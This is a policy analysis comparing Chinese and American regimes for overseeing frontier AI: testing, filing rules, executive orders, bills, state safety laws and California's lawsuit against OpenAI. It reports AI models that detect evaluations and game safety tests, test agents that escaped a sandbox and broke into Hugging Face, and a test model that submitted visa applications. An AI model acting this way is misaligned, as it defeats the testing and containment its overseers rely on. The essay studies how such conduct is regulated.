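The duty would have to apply during development, but the Interim Measures apply only once a service is offered to the public. Pass marks designed for content would also be a poor fit. Under the 2024 test, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for offensive remarks, most of which do limited damage individually. But a single complete and correct set of instructions for a pathogen could be enough to cause serious harm, so a regulator would need to know the worst that a determined expert could get from the model, which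 an average over random questions does not measure.

Testing is also getting harder. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no ability to detect when they are being evaluated to nearly the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, described a scenario in its reasoning as probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, its results can mislead state testers as easily as its developer.

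### What developers promise and publish

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teaming, in which testers attack a model. Another five companies joined when the commitments were updated in July 2025, and the new text added a promise to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Neither version specifies a capability at which a company would have to withhold a model, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the commitments.

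Very little of this testing is public. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, went through 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. For each release it looked for a published safety result that belonged to that specific model. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, gives the outcome:

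| Published by the developer | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that model, at any time | 31 | 3.6% |
| A safety result for that model, by launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no result that the firm could match to the model.

The percentages may make the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Nine developers cannot have released 857 frontier models in under six years, so most of the entries must be smaller or older models, some of which pose little danger. If the 31 published results are mainly for flagship models, disclosure is better where it matters most. The launch-day figure is harder to excuse, because even if all nine of those results were for flagships, the nine companies would have averaged only one each.

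A defender of the Chinese system can reply that companies shouldn't be judged by what they publish, because the state checks them and what it sees matters more. Companies may test in private, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges. DeepSeek, for instance, has reportedly run unpublished tests of whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks. The filing system also gives officials material that the public never sees.

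That reply works for content, because the company must file those results, but it is much weaker for dangerous capabilities. The published filing requirements cover the 31 risks in the standard and do not require DeepSeek to submit a test for self-replication. Officials may have asked for one anyway, since Chinese regulators often deal with companies informally, but outsiders cannot know. Confidential filing also does not help people abroad who download Chinese weights and have to judge the model for themselves.

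### Political content and dangerous capabilities

Measured against the seven criteria, China's regime does well at controlling what chatbots say about politics and much less well at controlling what models can do. Officials see a public service before launch and can put questions to it themselves, which most governments cannot insist on. They have no comparable right to see a frontier model while its developer is using it internally. Independent checking is also stronger for content. The CAC checks the company's content tests, whereas CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory examine dangerous capabilities, but no rule requires a bad result to delay a launch.

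Chinese authorities can stop a public AI service by refusing its filing or ordering the provider to suspend it, and they have used such powers. The threat gives companies a reason to be careful even without the prospect of a lawsuit after a disaster. But companies respond to the failures that regulators punish. If an offensive answer about the Party can shut a company out of the domestic market and a missing bioweapons test carries no penalty, its safety staff will spend their time preventing offensive answers. The censorship rules could therefore draw effort away from catastrophic risk, though they also require every company to build filters and monitoring that it could use to reduce that risk too.

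China's rules require fast incident reporting. Since November 2025, CAC rules have given most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident and operators of critical infrastructure one hour, compared with two days for the most urgent reports under the European code. The CAC rules cover harm to networks and data, so they would apply to a large cyberattack carried out with a model, but probably not to a model's failed attempt to deceive its developers during training. Employees who report such a near miss have little protection. A draft AI law by scholars under Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would protect whistleblowers, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China, but it has no official force.

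China's AI policy is more stable than the American federal government's because no election will reverse it. Regulatory capture is a more serious concern than the state's formal powers suggest, because the leaders who would have to halt a dangerous project also want China to lead in AI, and local governments compete for the companies that provincial regulators review. When safety and development conflict, no independent court or opposition party can force the government to address the conflict publicly. The best argument for the system is that one government plans for development and security together, but that is also a reason to worry about which it will put first.

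China can block foreign services that break its rules. It has also begun talking to the United States, the other country with frontier developers. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Xi said during the visit that AI must stay under human control. Neither government agreed to slow down, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". The incident channel could still help if a model escaped its developer's control in either country, provided that the developer had told its own government.

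## The United States: voluntary federal testing

No federal statute requires American developers to show the government a frontier model or to report that one has misbehaved. Federal agencies test models with companies' permission, under agreements with five developers and an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Members of Congress have drafted several bills to make testing compulsory, but Congress has passed none.

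### The market-led case

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* opens by crediting American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Part of the case for voluntary testing is that developers know their models best, and that the technology changes so fast that a binding standard would often be out of date. On this view, agencies can learn what they need by asking companies, which have a reason to answer because they also benefit from what the security agencies know.

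Supporters also argue that compulsory approval would slow down defenders. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank fix them before attackers exploit them, so delaying the model's release leaves the flaws open longer. This is a good argument against slow approval but a weaker one against requiring approval at all, because a government can keep a model from the public while letting trusted companies use it for repairs. The June order provides for this kind of early access.

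The argument about China has the most political force. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and PBS quotes him as saying he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". The final version cut the government's early access to a model from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR.

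A compulsory 30-day review would reduce the American lead by less than this suggests. Epoch AI put Chinese models seven months behind on average, so 30 days is about a seventh of the gap. If every American release came 30 days later, the gap would shrink by 30 days only once, because developers could train the next model while officials examined the last one. It would shrink more if reviews overran or stopped work inside the company, and it may have narrowed since Epoch AI measured it. Even so, competition with China is mainly an argument against long or open-ended reviews.

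### CAISI and its five agreements

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

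The new agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions avoids the main weakness of China's planned safety benchmark, which mostly measures refusals.

CAISI can test models for dangerous capabilities but cannot block their release. If its staff found that a model could help an amateur spread a pathogen, the developer would still decide whether to release it. Chinese officials can block a launch, but they mostly test for content rather than dangerous capabilities.

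### What the June order set up

Executive Order 14409 added a second testing arrangement, led by security officials. The order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new route of attack, and directs agencies to protect the government's own systems (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, which changed the administration's attitude to AI risk, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

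The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified set of benchmarks for cyber capabilities and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, are in charge of this work, while the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body, only has to be consulted. The NSA director must consult other officials before designating a model as covered.

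A developer that chooses to take part works with the government to find out whether its model is covered. It can then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before the first trusted partners receive it, and can help choose those partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that allowed two days would still be within the order's wording. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause ruling out any reading of the order that creates "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

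The benchmarks measure only cyber capability. They would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking, even if it was excellent at designing pathogens or tended to evade its developer's controls. CAISI's agreements are broad enough to cover these risks, but the order does not make the risks grounds for designation.

It was reasonable to start with cyber risk, but after six months the order's benchmarks still cover nothing else. Testers can measure hacking ability directly by giving a model a practice network and seeing whether it breaks in. They can't test biological danger by letting a novice make a pathogen, so they rely on question sets and harmless laboratory tasks. The NSA also has deep expertise in hacking and much less in biology.

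### From a private rulebook to an accord

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to clear up confusion about the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller AI companies were unhappy that the government did not publish the rules. A coalition made the same complaint in September in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is an advocacy group that favours stronger AI rules.

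The government has good grounds for keeping the benchmarks secret, because a developer that had seen the questions could train its model to do badly on them and so escape designation. Those grounds do not apply to the procedure. A small company cannot prepare for a review if it has never read what triggers one or what follows from it, whereas the companies at the 4 August meeting could at least ask.

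The administration then asked the largest companies to police themselves. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It says that Congress might eventually turn these steps into law.

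OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, which is evidence that self-policing can work, but only from one company on one occasion. The Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that developers differ widely in how careful they are. The companies were also already taking, or had already promised, some of the measures in the accord. The accord did not include Microsoft, one of CAISI's five partners, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five.

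A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force now handles the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. They also plan a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October.

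That meeting began to address the gap in the June order. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover attacks on computer systems and infrastructure, but also biological and other dual-use dangers, and how developers control their models and are held accountable for them. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI.

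In December the six companies agreed to dates for their promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 December each will set up an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, when each company also aims to convene an independent board committee. The auditors will therefore start before the standards exist, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company will also judge itself against standards it wrote.

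### The rival bills

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They asked for safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The bills in Congress differ on each point.

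An early proposal was the strictest about testing. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Energy Department before selling them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes participation as mandatory.

The main House effort relied on private auditors instead. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required third-party audits and reporting, protected whistleblowers and introduced civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In return, it would have relieved companies of some state AI laws by overriding them for three years.

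That bargain divided people who wanted federal regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its override of state laws. Bullock called it the best federal framework proposed so far, but judged it harmful overall as written because it displaced so much state law.

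The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with three backers from each party. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including any compute used for later substantial modifications (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore exceed the threshold if a substantial modification added another 3 × 10²⁵. Otherwise, a developer could avoid coverage by stopping just short of the threshold and finishing the training later. Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, says the bill also ties coverage to research spending, which spares start-ups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

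Senators discussed a different approach in September, under which developers would owe a duty of care and the Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Courts already judge negligence by whether someone took reasonable care, but this approach would let an official check before anyone was hurt. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September, the day of the White House accord. A week later, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which included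 a role for federal testing.

Anthropic had also been circulating a bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. It would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That standard is hard to meet for a danger nobody has seen before, and safety advocates called the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Next Web reported that Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

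The proposals that followed were much stronger. On 19 November Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a full draft followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these three bills.

| Proposal | Who tests | How the government enforces | State law |
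|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June | Private auditors | Civil penalties | Overrides some laws for three years |
| Senate talks, September | Developer, which must show reasonable care | Can block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators, who need no licence | Can ask a court to block a model | Overrides some laws |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Can block dangerous models | Stronger laws stand |
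| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve each advanced model | Stronger laws stand |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block models | Stronger laws stand |

Of the three later bills, only the SAFE AI Act would have government staff test the models. They would test them before release and also before internal deployment, which neither the June order nor China's filing system covers. The bill would also make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through unintended actions.

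Its most unusual provision concerns AI systems that do research to build better ones. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. That would be a very large power for an office that now tests models only with their owners' permission, and CAISI would need many more experts to use it well.

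The bill's worst weakness may be its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, or in September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. The revised FRONTIER Act has a different weakness, because it contains no binding federal safety standards. An auditor can check whether a developer kept its own promises, but that is of limited use if the promises were modest.

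Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers, and he said in September that he would "never stifle" the technology. Dropping the override of state laws may also make a deal harder, since companies stood to gain mainly from uniform rules. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. A law that made the accord's audits compulsory looks easier to pass than any of them.

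### How the federal arrangement measures up

Federal testing is most useful for letting officials examine models before release. The government obtained access to models from five leading developers without new legislation, and CAISI can examine them with their safeguards removed. Officials have no comparable access to internal deployment. They rely on companies to report what models are doing internally, and the planned warning system has no statutory basis.

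CAISI checks models independently of their developers, which most countries cannot do. The auditors under the accord are less independent because each company hires its own. Neither CAISI nor an auditor can halt a release. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models through export controls, but this was an improvised use of a law written for another purpose.

A developer that skipped an expensive precaution, like the one in the earlier example, would pay no fine under the federal scheme. Fear of angering the White House might make its executives more careful, but a company can't easily work out which precautions would satisfy officials whose rulebook is secret.

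The arrangement is also easy to undo. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's in January 2025, and the renegotiated CAISI agreements show that testing can change with the administration too. Industry influence is also visible. The government's early access shrank by two-thirds between drafts, and Trump said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. A statute would last longer, but it could also lock in a weak standard.

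The federal government can ask for early access to the leading American models, which gives it more influence over the frontier than any other government has. It has no early access to Chinese models. CAISI could download and test a Chinese open-weight model only after its public release.

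## The United States: state laws and lawsuits

While Congress has debated, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California has also sued OpenAI over how it tested its models. The case will show how much a court can do to make a frontier developer more careful.

### The case for states and courts

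The simplest argument for state laws is that somebody has to act. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but backed California's bill because "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington", according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. When those arrived, he said, government neither banned them nor left them alone, but built safeguards so that people could trust them.

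States, which CSIS calls laboratories of democracy, can also try out different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. So far, though, all three state laws follow one template. The main difference is that Illinois requires outside audits, which do not start until 2028.

Lawsuits can bring out facts that no regulator thought to ask for. A reporting law covers only the events its drafters listed, but in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath about anything relevant to the case. Courts can also apply the law of negligence and nuisance, which long predates computers, to dangers that legislatures haven't foreseen.

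### What California gave up after S.B. 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The first, S.B. 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes amendments that would have added third-party audits from 2028 and put a new state division under a Board of Frontier Models. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power.

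Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's first bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A year later he signed Wiener's second bill, S.B. 53.

The final version of S.B. 53 left out the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, the shutdown requirement, the board and the duties on computing providers. A mid-2025 version required annual audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the final vote.

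S.B. 53 mostly imposes a duty to disclose. Courts applying it ask whether a company followed its own plan and told the truth about it, not whether releasing a model was too dangerous, as they could have under S.B. 1047.

### What the three laws require

S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must address, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of using a model internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that honestly described a weak approach and then followed it would probably comply.

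The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Neither China's filing rules nor the federal testing agreements require anything like this. But officials see only the company's account of the risk and get no access to the model.

The weakest part of the law is its definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report within 15 days. Four kinds of event qualify:

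- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

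Only the last of these is a near miss. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos, S.B. 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

The definition failed in the law's first year. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. KQED found that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to the state, because it caused no deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion may not apply, since it covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. But a reporting rule that leaves this open to argument after such an incident needs rewriting. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that the work is unfinished.

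Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. S.B. 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovered a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

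Illinois copied most of this in S.B. 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, and added an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, while the state and the public get a redacted report. These protections are sensible, but the auditor checks compliance with the act and does not have to test the model, so a developer with a poor framework could pass every year.

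New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was more distinctive before legislators amended it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) now groups it with California's law as a common template. Lawyers disagree on the details. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say that New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at 100 people, but Davis Wright Tremaine says the Illinois law, which starts at 50, closely follows New York's amended definitions and thresholds.

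| | California, S.B. 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 |

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. Illinois can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Both laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a maximum fine in California is less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue. In the earlier example, a developer saved $1.5 billion a year by skipping a precaution. California would have to prove more than 1,500 violations a year, and win the maximum fine for each, for the fines to exceed that saving.

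A company can also be fined for breaking its promises, which gives it a reason to promise less. It can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### The fight over preemption

The Trump administration has wanted federal law to preempt, or override, state AI laws from the start. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 the president signed an order creating an AI litigation task force to challenge state laws in court, and again threatened to restrict funding. In March 2026, according to CSIS, the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state rules.

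Without Congress, the administration's position is weaker than the order implies. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or with the Constitution, for instance because it unduly burdens trade between states. Congress has passed no frontier safety statute for S.B. 53 to conflict with. Threats to withhold money may be more effective, because they can discourage a state from legislating at all. They did not discourage Illinois, which passed its law over strong opposition from the administration, as Levi and colleagues note.

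The best argument for preemption is that a frontier model is the same product in every state. Fifty different sets of rules would cost developers a lot in legal fees and add little safety, and legislators who answer only to Californians would be regulating an industry that the whole country's security depends on. California and Illinois accept this reasoning when it protects their own authority, since both states' laws bar cities from making frontier AI rules.

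The problems with a patchwork of state laws are so far mostly hypothetical, because the three laws are so similar. The California and Illinois laws also let officials designate an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, which developers could then follow instead of the state's. A federal law that required real testing and gave the government power to stop developers would be worth losing all three state laws for. Preemption without such a law would remove the only binding frontier safety rules in the country.

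### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control.

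California is relying on two old and very general laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards misled people. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares, and the alleged nuisance is the danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Neither law requires the state to show that somebody died, so the lawsuit can cover an incident that S.B. 53 did not cover.

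During the investigation that preceded the lawsuit, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. Still, more than 50 incidents were unknown to the public, and no reporting law had revealed them.

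The episode also shows the limits of a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. Bonta's office served one on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and sent little more than blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is right, the state got a total number of incidents but not the information it would need to prevent another. Discovery, the court-supervised exchange of evidence, should produce more, because a judge can punish a party that withholds it.

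California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalty would be $400,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer once against each defendant, the penalty would be $5 billion.

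The court order matters more for safety than the money. A judge could require better-isolated test environments and constant monitoring, perhaps with an outside expert to check them. Such an order would be stricter than any law an American legislature has passed, but it would bind only OpenAI, and a judge with no technical training would have to approve its terms.

OpenAI replies that California has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The complaint about being singled out is a poor defence of OpenAI's conduct, since its testing would be no safer if other companies had the same problem,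 but it is a better argument against relying on lawsuits. In July, KQED could find only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures. If the companies that disclose these failures are the ones that get sued, other companies will learn not to disclose theirs.

Other states have made similar claims about more ordinary harms. Florida sued OpenAI in June on grounds including negligence, deception and public nuisance, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable. Altman could not pay for a catastrophe either, but executives may take more interest in their company's testing if their own money is at stake.

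### Whether lawsuits can deter a catastrophe

A court usually has to decide who caused the harm. The Hugging Face case is about as easy as these cases get, because OpenAI has acknowledged that the agents were its own. An attack by an anonymous criminal who used one of several similar models would be much harder to trace, and the developer would argue that the criminal was to blame. Liability is therefore better suited to accidents in a developer's own laboratory than to misuse by outsiders.

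Courts are also slow. Santa Clara County in California sued makers of lead paint in 2000, in a case that eventually relied on a claim of public nuisance. The manufacturers settled for $305 million in 2019, after 19 years, which is longer than large language models have existed. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner, but only if somebody outside the company knows of the danger.

The judgment-proof problem arises again with the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no court to hear the case.

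Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed getting round this by having courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when a developer causes a small harm in a way that could easily have led to an enormous one. The company would pay for the risk of catastrophe after each near miss, while it still had money.

In the earlier example, the developer has $100 billion and a 1% yearly risk of doing $1 trillion of harm, so other people would bear $900 billion of the possible loss. Suppose the same weakness causes 100 near misses for every catastrophe, or one a year on average. If a court added $9 billion in punitive damages to each near miss, 100 awards would total the $900 billion that the developer couldn't pay after a catastrophe. The developer would then buy a $2 billion precaution that halved both risks, because it would save $4.5 billion a year in expected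 punitive damages on top of the $0.5 billion it already stood to save.

Nobody knows how many near misses occur for every catastrophe, so the right award can't be calculated reliably. If there were 1,000, it would be $0.9 billion instead of $9 billion, and a jury could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. American courts would also resist awards this large. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional, and $9 billion on top of a $10 million loss is 900 times as much. In addition, nobody can collect for a near miss that hurt no one, and a company facing a $9 billion award has a strong reason to hide the incident.

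Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance. Insurers, with their own money at risk, would inspect developers and charge careless ones more. This is attractive for moderate losses, but no insurer is likely to sell $1 trillion of cover. Insurers set prices from past claims, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. They also depend on most customers not claiming at once, and a single flaw in a widely used model could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day.

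Congress faced this difficulty with nuclear power and passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each operator of a large reactor must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. The act caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide how to handle any remaining losses.

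The shared pool gives each nuclear operator a financial reason to care how the others behave, which frontier developers largely lack. But the amounts would suit AI poorly, because the United States has more than 90 reactors and only a handful of frontier developers. Six companies filling a $16 billion pool would owe about $2.7 billion each, and the pool would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss. The cap also frees companies from paying for losses above it, which are the ones that matter most in AI. Nuclear operators also accept licences and inspections, so the public does not depend on liability to keep reactors safe.

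A bill in Illinois would have given developers the liability protection without the inspections. According to PPC Land, S.B. 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it met a further condition. The bill's definition of critical harm includes the death or serious injury of 100 people. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while still making the technology available. Weil told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible", because developers would get almost total protection in return for very little. He is right about the incentives, since the shield would remove the deterrence that liability still provides against the largest harms. In July, Pritzker signed the audit law, not S.B. 3444.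 S.B. 53 also leaves ordinary lawsuits alone, because it says that its duties are in addition to those under other laws.

### The states against the seven criteria

The states do best at finding out what happens inside companies, although the standard so far is low. Developers must report the risks of internal use in quarterly summaries, and could be fined for a false one. No state official can examine a model before release. Independent checking will not begin until the Illinois audits in 2028, and those will review only paperwork.

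No state agency can halt a dangerous model on its own authority. An attorney general would first have to find out about the danger, then ask a judge for an emergency order, which might take days. The fines are far too small to change an expensive decision. A large lawsuit could be enough, but its cost is so unpredictable that a company may treat it as bad luck.

Near-miss reporting is poor because the laws define incidents narrowly. California keeps the reports it receives out of public records, which may encourage companies to be frank. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, which other developers could learn from if companies submit reports.

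State law is fairly resistant to a change of president, and a lobbyist who wins over one legislature still has to deal with the others and with elected attorneys general. Those attorneys general are tempted to choose cases that will attract publicity. However, industry pressure weakened the laws while legislators were writing them, and a single act of Congress could override all three.

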